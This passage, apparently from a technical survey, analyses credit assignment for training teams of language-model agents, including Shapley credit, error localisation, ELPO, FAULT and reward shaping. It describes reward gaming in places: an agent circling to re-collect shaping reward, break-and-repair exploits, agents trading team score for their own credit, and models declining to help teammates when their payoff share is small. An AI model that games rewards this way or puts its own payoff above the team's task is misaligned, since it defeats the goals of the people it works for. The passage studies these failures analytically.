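Suppose the Planner and the Database agent together find the right delivery time, and the Analyst then changes it to a wrong one. The Analyst's stand-in passes on the Database agent's figure unchanged. The Planner and the Database agent score 1 without the Analyst, and every other coalition scores 0, including the full team.

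The Planner raises the score only when it joins second, after the Database agent. This is one of the six joining orders, so the Planner's credit is 1/6, and the Database agent gets the same by symmetry. The Analyst lowers the score by 1 whenever it joins last, which happens in two of the six orders, so its credit is −1/3. The credits sum to zero, and only the agent that caused the failure has negative credit. An agent that tried to repair the damage without changing any coalition's score would get zero credit.

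The calculation takes six replays. Leave-one-out credit takes three and gives 0, 0 and −1, so it also identifies the Analyst.

Neither rule works when the failed agent was doing a necessary job. If the Database agent filters on the wrong date column and its stand-in returns an empty table, every coalition scores 0, so every credit is 0. The Database agent's credit becomes negative only if its stand-in can write a better query. Even then, the credit identifies the agent at fault but not which of its responses was wrong. CDC, a 2025 method described in *LongRCA Bench* (2026), combines Shapley credit for agents with a separate causal analysis over time to predict the critical step.

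### Searching for the first error

Yang and colleagues look for the faulty response directly. A judge reads a *prefix*, the run up to and including some response, and decides whether the run is still viable. The first error is the last response in the shortest prefix the judge rejects. To limit the number of checks, they propose a binary search. The judge starts with the first half of the run. If the run is still viable at that point, the search continues in the second half; otherwise, it continues in the first. For a run of 30 responses, this takes at most five checks.

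The search relies on the verdict changing only once, but the verdict changes again when an agent repairs an error. In both runs below, the Database agent filters on the wrong date column in response 2, and the Analyst leaves out the late deliveries in response 6. The Database agent corrects its query in response 3 of run A and in response 5 of run B.

| Viable after response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
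|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Run B | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

In run A, the judge checks prefixes 4 (viable), 6 (not viable) and 5 (viable), so the search returns response 6. It misses the first error but happens to find the one that made the run fail. In run B, the judge checks prefixes 4, 2 and 1, and the search returns response 2, an error the agent later repaired. The runs contain the same mistakes, but the search attributes the failure to a different agent in each. Checking every prefix in order would always find response 2. Checking backwards from the end would find response 6 in both runs, which is more useful for training.

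Yang and colleagues say they don't assume that one error invalidates everything after it, but their binary search needs an assumption of that kind. The search would work with a stricter meaning of "viable", where the judge asks whether any continuation could still succeed. An error that is later repaired never made the run unviable, and once no continuation can succeed, the run stays unviable, so the verdict changes only once. But the search then finds the step that made success impossible, which may come long after the mistake. If the Database agent could rewrite its query at any time, the run stays recoverable until the Analyst submits the final answer, so the search identifies the final answer as the error.

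### OmegaPRM and credit for repairs

The binary search comes from work on mathematical solutions by a single model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed OmegaPRM in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* to collect training data for process reward models. OmegaPRM samples eight completions of a prefix and counts the prefix as correct if at least one reaches the right answer, rather than asking a judge. It also keeps the completions and searches them for further errors. With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 75 times as many labels as sampling completions at every step.

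Luo and colleagues report that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 51% to 69.4%, but most of that gain came from voting. A plain majority vote over 64 solutions scored 67.2%, and weighting the votes with the process reward model added 2.2 points. They also tried labelling each prefix with the fraction of its completions that succeeded, which distinguishes a step that makes success unlikely from one that rules it out. This gave a more accurate reward model than yes-or-no labels did (70.1% against 63.3%).

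Yang and colleagues describe OmegaPRM as marking everything after the first error invalid. Luo and colleagues assume only that labels up to the first error are enough, and their search stops there. Neither version rewards a later repair. This matters little for a single chain of mathematical reasoning, but more for a team in which one agent may notice another's mistake.

Suppose the Database agent uses the wrong date column, the Analyst asks it to check the dates, the Database agent insists they are right, and the Analyst reports the wrong figure. Under the stricter rule, all four responses are invalid. Yang and colleagues have a second judge label each response after the first error 1 if it steers the run back towards success and 0 if it goes along with the failure. The Analyst's request gets 1, and the last two responses get 0. However, their preference pair uses only the first error and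 a better alternative, so they leave open how the request's label would be used in training.

### How well models find errors

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for locating errors in failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, human annotators identified the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest step whose correction alone would turn the failure into a success. The benchmark has 126 runs from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones.

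In *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best current models found the decisive step in about half of 126 runs. Eleven models were shown all the steps of each run at once, with each step cut to at most 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 did best with 45.2%, against 11.9% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% over repeated attempts. Changing the prompting method, for example to a binary search, rarely helped.

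*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports similar figures for GPT-5 on the same part of the benchmark, with 41.8% for a binary search and 49.2% for the best prompting method, ErrorProbe. Producing a shortlist is easier than picking out the single decisive step. The paper's own method, SOAP, which learns without step labels, ranked that step among its top three in 74.6% of runs. A trainer who can do some re-runs could use such a shortlist to choose which steps to check.

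Identifying the agent responsible for an error can be much easier than identifying the step. In a test with inserted errors, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 identified the right agent in 100% and 97.4% of runs, but the right step in only about 51%. They identified the agent, step and error type correctly in about a quarter of runs. When a simpler prompt requested only the step, accuracy rose to 58.8% and 57.2%. Most of the remaining wrong answers were steps after the true error, by a median of eight steps. Model judges therefore tend to select a consequence of the error, and training on their answers would penalise responses that were reasonable given the agent's input.

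#### How reliable the labels are

These accuracies depend on the quality of the labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs in Who&When contain a crash caused by the model provider's content filter. In 25 of them, the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute the failure to an agent in all 25. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) shows that the position of the labels can also inflate scores. On one set of retail tasks, a method that always names the last step is right 96% of the time.

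Who&When Pro avoids labeling errors after the fact. Its builders inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave 12,326 runs with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). However, the errors are artificial, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) tested error labels on natural failures by continuing runs from different points to estimate the chance of success. If a labelled step is the real error, that chance should drop when the agent takes it. It didn't drop at 9 of the 12 tested steps that a model had labelled, or at 5 of the 10 that a person had labelled. The model and the person gave exactly the same answer for only 15 of 30 failed runs. The samples are small, but they suggest that a trainer who penalised labelled steps would often penalise ones that did no measurable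 harm.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished run isn't enough to distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They cite an earlier study of multi-agent failures, which found that missing or poor verification was also common in successful runs. They say any claim about the cause should rest on a re-run, or on a method validated against re-runs.

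Re-runs also need checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each one five times. The restored copies always behaved the same as each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool-failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. This happened because the saved state didn't include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference. The final grade was the same throughout, so comparing only grades would not have revealed the fault.

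### ELPO: searching by re-running

Error-localized policy optimization (ELPO), the method of Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from the Irrecoverable*, searches for the error by re-running the task from points inside a failed run. It trains a single agent that solves problems with tools such as a code interpreter. For each problem, the trainer has a budget of 16 runs, including partial ones:

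1. The agent attempts the problem until three attempts have failed. The trainer picks the failure in which the model's uncertainty about its next token rose most between its first response and its responses to tool results.
2. The trainer keeps the first half of that run and samples one to three new endings. If any ending succeeds, the error must come later, and otherwise the search moves to the earlier half.
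3. The search repeats until one step is left, which ELPO treats as the first irrecoverable step. If any budget remains, the trainer starts again with new attempts.

ELPO also uses the new endings for training. Half of each step's advantage comes from comparing the endings that branch off at the same point, and half from comparing complete runs. GRPO's clipping normally stops an update from pushing a token's probability down further once it has fallen by 20%. ELPO raises that limit to 31.5% for the located step and everything after it, including failed attempts at repair.

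A few failed endings can't establish that a step is irrecoverable. If the agent would still succeed 30% of the time, three new endings all fail with probability 0.34, and a single one fails with probability 0.7. After such a failure, the search moves to the earlier half of the run and can't return to the later half. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that rare successes can mislead the search and that the located step may shift as the agent improves or the budget changes.

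The ELPO paper checked the located steps by testing how recoverable failed runs were from each point, using problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. ELPO found the first irrecoverable step in 66.8% of cases, compared with 47.4% for choosing the step where the model was most uncertain and 32.6% for choosing at random. The random figure implies that a typical run had only about three steps to choose from, so the test gives little evidence of how well ELPO would work on runs of 30 steps.

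ELPO averaged 60.7% over seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the strongest rival, DemyAgent, averaged 59.4%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 72.6% and 71.9%. The gains are 1.3 and 0.7 percentage points, which Liang and colleagues report in relative terms as 2.2% and 1.0%.

Choosing branching points without the binary search lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 48.1% to 45.8%. Removing the finer advantages lowered it to 43.4%. Comparing alternative endings seems to matter more than choosing exactly where they branch off, although the test has only 30 problems.

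### When every run has the same outcome

ELPO's extra endings can also help when every complete run in a group fails. All GRPO advantages are then zero, but one successful ending gives the trainer something to compare the failures with.

Groups in which every run fails or every run succeeds are common. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent with eight runs per task. In the first iteration, all eight runs failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of 16 WebShop tasks. In another ALFWorld experiment, described below, the share of groups with eight successes rose from 11.6% to 70.3% as the agent improved, while the share with eight failures fell from 46.3% to 5.6%.

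Individual responses can receive different credit even when the task scores are equal. Fan and colleagues use a separate model to estimate how likely each step is to have made progress, then compare that estimate with the average over the task's eight runs. In ALFWorld groups where every run failed, steps in which the agent went somewhere new, opened something or handled an object made up a fifth of all steps but nearly all of the top tenth by credit. Adding this credit to GRPO raised the final success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% in familiar rooms.

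### FAULT: putting a price on errors

*My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) introduced FAULT, which has the agent diagnose its own runs and converts the diagnoses into penalties. It penalises errors in successful runs too, so it can also learn from groups with eight successes.

#### Diagnosis and prices

Before reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model than the agent, reads sample runs and lists their errors. Each entry gives the error's type, its step and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects entries whose quotation doesn't match the step, which removed 4.6% of entries on ALFWorld. This check catches invented quotations, but it can't establish whether the quoted action was a mistake. The trainer then fine-tunes the agent to reproduce the accepted diagnoses, and from then on the agent diagnoses its own runs.

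The diagnoses don't specify how much each type of error matters, so FAULT estimates this from task outcomes. It compares successful and failed runs of the same task, which prevents a hard task from making every error in it look costly. For two runs of which one succeeded, and for a single type of error, the model is

$$P(\text{run 1 is the success}) \;=\; \frac{e^{\beta x_1}}{e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}}$$

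where x is the number of errors of that type divided by the number of steps in the run. If β is −5 and the error rates are 0.1 and 0.3, run 1 is the success with probability 0.73. FAULT fits one β for each type of error and uses larger groups in the same way. The type with the most negative β gets a price of 1, the other negative ones get proportionally lower prices, and types that don't go with failure cost nothing. During training, the trainer refits the prices every ten updates.

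The penalties assigned to steps measure association with failure, which is the weakness that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe. A lost agent may revisit the same rooms until time runs out, and the revisits then get a high penalty although they are partly a result of the failure.

#### Splitting the penalty

To calculate a run's total penalty P, FAULT multiplies each error rate by that error's weight, adds the results, caps the sum at 1, and multiplies it by a penalty strength. It also keeps P below the difference in reward between success and failure. It then splits P among the cited steps in proportion to the weights of their errors.

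Suppose using the wrong date column has a weight of 1 and repeating a query has a weight of 0.4. In a ten-step run, the agent uses the wrong column in step 3 and repeats queries in steps 5 and 6. The weighted error rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.18, and with a penalty strength of 0.5 the total penalty is 0.09. Step 3 gets 0.05 of that, and steps 5 and 6 get 0.02 each.

The shares add up to the penalty. Every step still receives the full task score, and the trainer then subtracts that step's share and compares the result with the other steps in the group. If every run in the group failed, the cited steps end up below the average and the others slightly above it.

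#### Usable groups and located errors

Zhu and colleagues measured how many ALFWorld training groups each of three methods could learn from, starting from the same fine-tuned agent. They counted a group as usable if the gap between its highest and lowest credit exceeded 5% of the method's average gap in groups with mixed outcomes. By this measure, 95% of groups were usable for FAULT, 41% for GRPO and 72% for GiGPO, which also compares steps taken from similar situations in different runs. The threshold is low, and a group can meet it even if its credits are wrong.

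Zhu and colleagues tested the credits on 300 failed runs in which another language model had marked the decisive error without seeing the credits. They ranked each run's steps from largest penalty to smallest and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the marked step, so a perfect method would score 1. FAULT scored 0.494, GiGPO 0.303 and random ranking 0.266. FAULT gave its largest penalty to the marked step in 82 runs, compared with 21 for GiGPO, so it did clearly better but still chose a different step in most runs. The marked errors are also only a model's judgement and were not confirmed by re-running the tasks.

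Before reinforcement learning began, the agent located the most important error within two steps of the position the teacher gave in 48% of test runs, below the 60% threshold Zhu and colleagues had set.

#### How much comes from the supervised start

FAULT fine-tunes its agent before reinforcement learning, a step that ordinary GRPO and GiGPO skip, so Zhu and colleagues also trained agents with both of those methods from FAULT's fine-tuned starting point. The table shows the results with a 4-billion-parameter model.

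| | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | 73.9% | 68.5 | 40.8% |
| GRPO, supervised start | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO, supervised start | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

On ALFWorld, FAULT scores 41.7 points higher than plain GRPO, and the supervised start alone accounts for 22.3 of those points (53%). FAULT's lead over GiGPO is 17.1 points, of which the supervised start accounts for 6.7 (39%). The remaining 10.4 points correspond to 14 of the 134 test tasks. On WebShop, the supervised start accounts for 15 points of FAULT's 20-point lead over GiGPO. The other 5 may not come from the diagnoses either, because FAULT used WebShop's partial scores in training and the other methods didn't.

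On the search questions, FAULT scored 1.9 and 2.7 points lower than the two competing methods trained from the same starting point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that step-level credit helps less here because a run has at most four steps, so the final reward already comes soon after any mistake.

The ALFWorld result also depends heavily on how the penalty strength changes during training. FAULT raises it from a low value to a peak and then lowers it to zero. With a constant strength, success fell to 79.1%, slightly below GiGPO from the same starting point. Fixing the prices at their initial values and removing the cap made little difference, and success was 89.6%. The variants came from different stages of development and some differed in several ways, so they don't isolate the effect of any one component.

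## What conservation, sign and bounds guarantee

FAULT and AttnSR both change a run's total reward, but the label rule of Yang and colleagues does not. Yang and colleagues list credit conservation and bounded credit among their framework's guarantees, and present negative credit as a way to penalise harm. Conservation has a precise consequence when one learner receives all the credits, but a much weaker one when several agents each receive a share.

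### Conservation over time

Arjona-Medina and colleagues call two versions of a task *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy (an agent's rule for choosing responses) has the same expected total reward in both. The same policy is therefore best in both versions. Credits that add up to the task score in every run meet a stricter condition, because the totals agree in each run and not only on average.

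So moving the score between steps of a run can't change which policy is best or how two mediocre policies rank. The second guarantee matters more in practice because a trained language model rarely reaches the best policy.

The result holds only if the credits add up in failed runs as well as successful ones. Yang and colleagues use preference pairs for failed runs, so the result covers only half of their framework. The runs must also end, and the trainer must not discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.95 per response, a credit of 1 on the tenth response is worth only 0.63 at the start of the run. An approach that scores 0.7 with its credit on the first response would then beat one that scores 1 with its credit on the tenth.

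The trainer also has to count the rewards that come after a response. If it scales each update by the response's own credit alone, the total doesn't enter the update and conserving it achieves nothing. (Counting only later rewards raises a separate difficulty when a response's credit depends on later responses, as it does under the label rule.)

A division can conserve the score and still be a bad one. Four equal shares of 0.2125 conserve the delivery run's 0.85, and so does giving all of it to the faulty query. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that their optimal redistribution requires each response's expected credit to equal the change in the expected score. A response's own credit then differs from its expected final score only by a baseline that doesn't depend on the response. They also caution that convergence to the best policy is difficult to prove, because training can settle on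 a worse one.

### Potential-based shaping

A trainer can also keep the task score and add rewards to it, which is called reward shaping. It fails badly when done carelessly. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, because it collected the reward again on every lap.

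Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping in 1999 that avoids this. The trainer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each situation the agent can be in, and adds

$$F(s, s') \;=\; \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

whenever the agent moves from situation s to situation s′. Here γ is the discount, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. Riding towards the goal raises the potential, and riding away lowers it by the same amount, so a full circle earns nothing.

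Adding up these terms over a run of N steps shows why the best policy stays the same. The potentials between the first and the last cancel, as the critic's predictions did earlier, which leaves

$$U_\Phi \;=\; U + \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where U is the original total and U_Φ is the total with shaping. No response can affect Φ(s₀), because it is fixed before the agent starts. The last potential is a different matter, since the agent's responses determine where the run ends.

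*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that the potential of the final state can reverse the agent's preferences. In one example, the agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in a state with no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, the shaped rewards for entering them are 110 and 1,000, so the agent chooses the state with no reward. Setting the potential to zero wherever a run ends prevents this. That includes runs that stop at a turn limit, which are common for language model agents.

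The critic's credits in the delivery run are an example of this method, with the critic's prediction as the potential. The potential goes from 0.6 to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, and then to 0 at the end, so the shaping rewards are +0.1, −0.4, +0.5 and −0.8. Adding the score of 0.85 to the last reward gives +0.05, and the four rewards then match the advantages calculated earlier. Credits therefore don't have to add up to exactly R to keep the best policy, as long as the difference (here the first prediction, 0.6) is fixed before the run starts.

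Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can remain very slow. This objection is weaker when the potential is accurate. In the delivery run, the last shaping term cancels 0.80 of the 0.85 delayed reward. Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential equals the best achievable expected score.

A bad potential can still slow learning and waste exploration, although the best policy stays the same, according to lecture slides from Brown University (2024). Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several standard algorithms that learn a value for each action, shaping has the same effect on every update as starting from different initial estimates. The potential is therefore like a first guess, which experience can correct.

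A shaping reward of any other form changes the best policy in at least one environment, but not necessarily in all of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

### When the added rewards change the total

AttnSR's rewards aren't potential-based, and *AttnSR* acknowledges that they lack the guarantee that potential-based rewards have. They add 0.25·C·(R − R̄) to a run's total, where C is the confidence, R is the run's score and R̄ is the running average score.

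If C were the same in every run, the ranking of policies wouldn't change, because a higher score would always mean a proportionally higher total. The ranking can change when C differs between runs. In an extreme case with R̄ at 0.5, one policy succeeds in 80% of runs, and its confidence is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Another succeeds in 85% of runs, but its confidence is 0 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. The first policy's average total is 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.90, and the second's is 0.85 − 0.15 × 0.125 ≈ 0.83, so training favours the policy that fails more often.

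Because of the factor of 0.25, the added total can vary by at most 0.25 between runs for a given R̄. The policy with the highest shaped reward therefore has an average score at most 0.25 below that of the best policy. This is a loose limit for an agent that already succeeds in 91% of tasks.

### Conservation among agents

Return equivalence applies when one learner maximises the sum of all the credits. If each agent instead trains only on its own credit, an agent's credit can rise while the team's score falls.

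Suppose the delivery team has only a Database agent and an Analyst. The Database agent can return the individual orders (option A), which are of little use until someone interprets them. Or it can compute a figure itself (option B), which is fairly good on its own, but the Analyst then makes it slightly worse.

| | A: individual orders | B: finished figure |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the Database agent alone | 0.2 | 0.8 |
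| Score of the Analyst alone | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score of both together | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Database agent's Shapley credit | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Analyst's Shapley credit | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Database agent's leave-one-out credit | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The Shapley credits add up to the team's score in both columns, but the Database agent gets more credit for option B, which lowers the team's score by 0.3. In a group with equal numbers of both options, the average credit is 0.575. Option B therefore gets an advantage of +0.075 and option A gets −0.075, so training makes the worse option more likely.

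Half of the Database agent's Shapley credit comes from the order in which it joins first, where its contribution is what it can do without the Analyst. In a team of n agents, the full team's score has a weight of 1/n in each agent's Shapley credit. The rest depends on smaller teams that the trainer doesn't intend to use. Leave-one-out credit compares the full team's score with the Analyst's score alone. The Database agent's choice doesn't affect the Analyst's score alone, so leave-one-out credit favours option A.

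This contradicts Yang and colleagues' claim that sabotage can't increase an agent's own share because it reduces the total to be divided. Option B reduces the total from 1.0 to 0.7, but the Database agent's share of it rises from 50% to 93%.

#### Rules that divide each result locally

Conservation makes misalignment unavoidable only when combined with further restrictions. Giving each agent half of the team's score also conserves it, and the Database agent then gets 0.5 for option A and 0.35 for option B, so it earns more from the option with the higher team score.

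Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, study games in which agents choose which resources to work on. They consider reward rules that are local, scalable and budget-balanced. A local rule divides the value produced at each resource among the agents that chose it. Scalable means roughly that the same rule works for any set of agents and resources, and budget-balanced means that the rule conserves the total. They prove that no such rule can guarantee that the best arrangement for the system is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. They also prove that guaranteeing an equilibrium in which no agent randomises requires computing a Shapley value.

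For example, two agents can each work on one of two questions, worth 1 and 0.4, and one agent is enough to answer either. The team's highest total is 1.4, with one agent on each question. But under the Shapley rule, the agent on the 0.4 question would get 0.5 by joining the other agent and splitting the credit for the larger question. The team's total would then fall to 1. Under leave-one-out credit, the agent would get nothing for joining, so it would stay on its own question.

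The impossibility result applies to rules that must work in every such game, but some rules do well in particular games. The earlier *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (Marden and Wierman, 2009) gets around the impossibility by letting each agent's reward depend on additional information, called a state. A trainer of language model agents has access to the whole run, so it can more simply reward every agent for the whole team's result instead of using a local rule.

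#### When effort is costly

A better-known impossibility result comes from economics. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studies teams in which members dislike effort and their pay can depend only on total output, because nobody can observe individual effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, proves in full that no rule that always divides exactly the whole output among the members can make the most efficient effort levels an equilibrium. The proof assumes that the team has at least two members, that they care only about their pay and their own effort, and that output rises smoothly with effort.

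A simple case shows the core of the argument. Each of two workers can add 1 to the output at a personal cost of 0.6. If one of them shirks, the output falls from 2 to 1. Since nobody can tell who shirked, a rule that deters both has to cut each worker's pay by at least 0.6, or 1.2 in all. But a rule that always pays out the whole output can cut total pay by only 1, the amount the output fell.

Dropping conservation solves this problem. For example, each worker might get 0.7 if the output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. Both then work, and the remaining 0.6 isn't paid to either of them. Holmstrom argues that this gives firms with an outside owner an advantage over partnerships, because the owner can run a scheme that doesn't pay out everything. Rasmusen's *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (1987) shows that when members dislike risk, a rule that pays out everything can sometimes still produce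 efficient effort, by punishing all but one of them after a poor result.

Two of Holmstrom's assumptions often fail for language model agents. The trainer can read every response, so effort isn't hidden, and effort doesn't reduce an agent's reward unless the trainer penalizes tokens or tool calls. The trainer also doesn't have to make the agents' rewards add up to the task score. When a team of three scores 0.85 under a shared reward, each agent receives 0.85, for a total of 2.55.

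If effort carries no penalty, an agent with a shared reward has no incentive to stay idle, because anything that raises the team's expected score also raises its own expected reward. Any free-riding then comes only from noisy updates.

Penalties for effort change this. Suppose a check by the Planner incurs a token penalty of 0.02 and raises the team's chance of success by 0.05. If the Planner receives the full score as its reward, it gains 0.03 on average from the check. If it receives a third of the score, it gains 0.017 and loses 0.02, so it learns to skip the check. Even with the full score, the penalty appears in every run and the benefit in only one run in twenty, so the Planner may learn to avoid the penalty before it learns that the check helps.

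*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether current models respond to such incentives. An agent can either answer its own question for a reward of 0.35 or pay a fee to find a hidden hazard that threatens another agent. Finding the hazard makes the team succeed, which is worth 1.0 in total, and the experiment varies the agent's share of this fixed total. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 by helping, so it gains only if its share is above 45%, although the team gains in every case.

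GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when doing so would leave it 0.05 worse off, and always helped when doing so would leave it 0.05 better off. Nemotron-3 Ultra helped in none of 405 decisions just below the break-even point and in 404 of 405 just above it. Changing how a fixed total was divided was therefore enough to switch both models between not helping and helping. Other models followed their own payoffs less closely. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping would leave it worse off, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered questions about the payoffs without error. All the models were responding to payoffs stated in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't measure how training on such rewards would change them.

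Grześ describes two independent proofs that potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of a multi-agent game, and one of them allows each agent its own potential. The potential must still be zero at the end of the run, because a nonzero final potential can create a new equilibrium. If this condition is met, a trainer can give every agent the full task score plus its own shaping rewards without changing which joint behaviours are equilibria.

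### What negative credit adds

Negative credit separates an agent that damages the result from one that does nothing. It also prevents an agent from gaining reward by breaking something and repairing it. If a good query raises the predicted score from 0.3 to 0.8, a Database agent that spoils the query and then restores it gets −0.5 and then +0.5. Without the negative credit, it would gain 0.5 each time it repeated this.

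The sign of a credit doesn't determine the direction of the update, though, because trainers usually subtract a baseline first. Suppose three responses have credits of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. If the baseline is their average, 0.2, their advantages are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Credits of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 give the same advantages, although none of them is negative. The update depends on the gap between a harmful response's credit and those of the alternatives, so adding the same constant to every credit has no effect.

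Training also discourages a response with zero credit whenever the baseline is positive, so penalising a harmful response differs only in degree from leaving it unrewarded.

A helpful response can receive positive credit and still have a negative advantage. Under the label rule, a correct query received 0.5 in the earlier example with three responses and 0.12 in the one with ten, although the agent's total credit was 0.6 in both. If the trainer uses the average of these two credits, 0.31, as the baseline, the correct query in the longer run has an advantage of −0.19, so the update makes it less likely.

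### Bounds on one response and on the whole run

The label rule gives a response with label s the weight 1/k + λ(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average label of the agent's k responses. Yang and colleagues observe that s and s̄ both lie between −1 and 1, so the weight can't exceed 1/k + 2λ in size. The true limit is lower because s̄ includes the response's own label. The gap is largest when one response is labelled +1 and all the others −1, and it is then 2(1 − 1/k). This gives

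$$\frac{1}{k} - 2\lambda\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr) \;\le\; w_t \;\le\; \frac{1}{k} + 2\lambda\Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Bigr)$$

Even with λ at its maximum of 0.5, the upper limit is 1 and the lower limit is 2/k − 1, so no response's credit can exceed its agent's in size. The agent's credit lies between −1 and 1 because it is an average of differences between scores from 0 to 1. Clipping credits to that range, an optional safeguard that Yang and colleagues propose, would therefore change nothing unless the trainer had first enlarged the credits, for example by dividing them by a small sum of Shapley values.

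A limit on each response doesn't limit the whole run. The table shows the weights for an agent with 20 responses, half labelled +1 and half −1.

| | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each response labelled +1 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Each response labelled −1 | −0.45 | −0.05 |
| Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of their absolute values | 10 | 2 |

With λ = 0.5, the absolute values of the rewards and penalties add up to ten times the agent's credit. An agent with a credit of 0.6 receives 3.3 in rewards and 2.7 in penalties. When labels are split evenly like this, the absolute total is λk times the credit, so it grows with the number of responses, reaching 100 times the credit at 200 responses. If the trainer sums the updates from all responses, long runs will dominate the batch even when the agent contributed no more in them.

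Single labels also matter more than Yang and colleagues suggest. They write that an occasional wrong label does limited harm because it only redistributes an agent's own credit. But if the judge changes one of the ten +1 labels to −1, that response's weight drops from 0.55 to −0.40. This drop equals 95% of the agent's credit, and each of the other 19 responses gains 5%.

AttnSR instead caps the sum of the absolute values of its added rewards at 0.25 for a run of any length, and FAULT similarly caps the total penalty. The drawback is that individual rewards shrink as runs get longer. With 19 earlier responses, the average added reward is at most 0.013, which noise in the task score can easily hide.

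The label rule could have such a cap and still satisfy conservation. Its absolute weights sum to at most 1 + λk, so setting λ to the smaller of 0.5 and 2/k would limit the absolute total to three times the agent's credit. For 20 responses, this gives λ = 0.1, as in the last column of the table.

### Clipping and rescaling

Rescaling the credits within a run can stabilise training without changing their relative proportions. Clipping can change the proportions, although Yang and colleagues write that neither method does. The table shows the credits for the Database agent's three responses from the earlier example, clipped at a limit of 0.3.

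| | Original credit | Clipped at ±0.3 | Rescaled so the largest is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct query | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Repeated listing of columns | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Query on the wrong date column | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.06 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

Both methods break conservation. Clipping also lowers the value of the correct query from 2.5 to 1.5 times that of the redundant listing. Clipping the agent's credit before dividing it among the agent's responses would preserve their proportions but change the proportions between agents.

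Clipping can reverse the sign of the total. Suppose an agent earns a credit of 0.6 for the team, two of its responses are labelled +1 and eight are labelled −1, and λ is 0.5. The two good responses get 0.54 each and the other eight get −0.06 each. With a limit of 0.2 per response, the good responses contribute only 0.4 while the others still subtract 0.48, so the agent's total becomes −0.08.

Rescaling causes a different problem if the factor varies from run to run. If all three of the Database agent's responses have the same label, each gets 0.2. Rescaling raises each to 0.3, for a total of 0.9, compared with 0.36 for the run in the table. The agent contributed 0.6 in both runs, but training now favours behaviour that gets uniform labels. Using one factor for all runs avoids this, because it has the same effect on a plain policy-gradient update as changing the learning rate.

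## Training with step rewards by policy gradient

Before updating the model's weights, the trainer may add a step's credit to the task score, sum it with later credits, subtract a baseline, divide by a standard deviation and spread the result over the response's tokens. Each of these calculations can remove a property that the credit had at the start.

### Reward, advantage or weight

Suppose a run scores 1.0 and its three responses have credits of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.6. The trainer can use the credits as rewards, as advantages, or as weights on an advantage computed for the whole run. The table shows the number that multiplies each response's gradient in each case, before subtracting any further baseline. In the last column, the run advantage is +0.5 and the weights are scaled to average 1.

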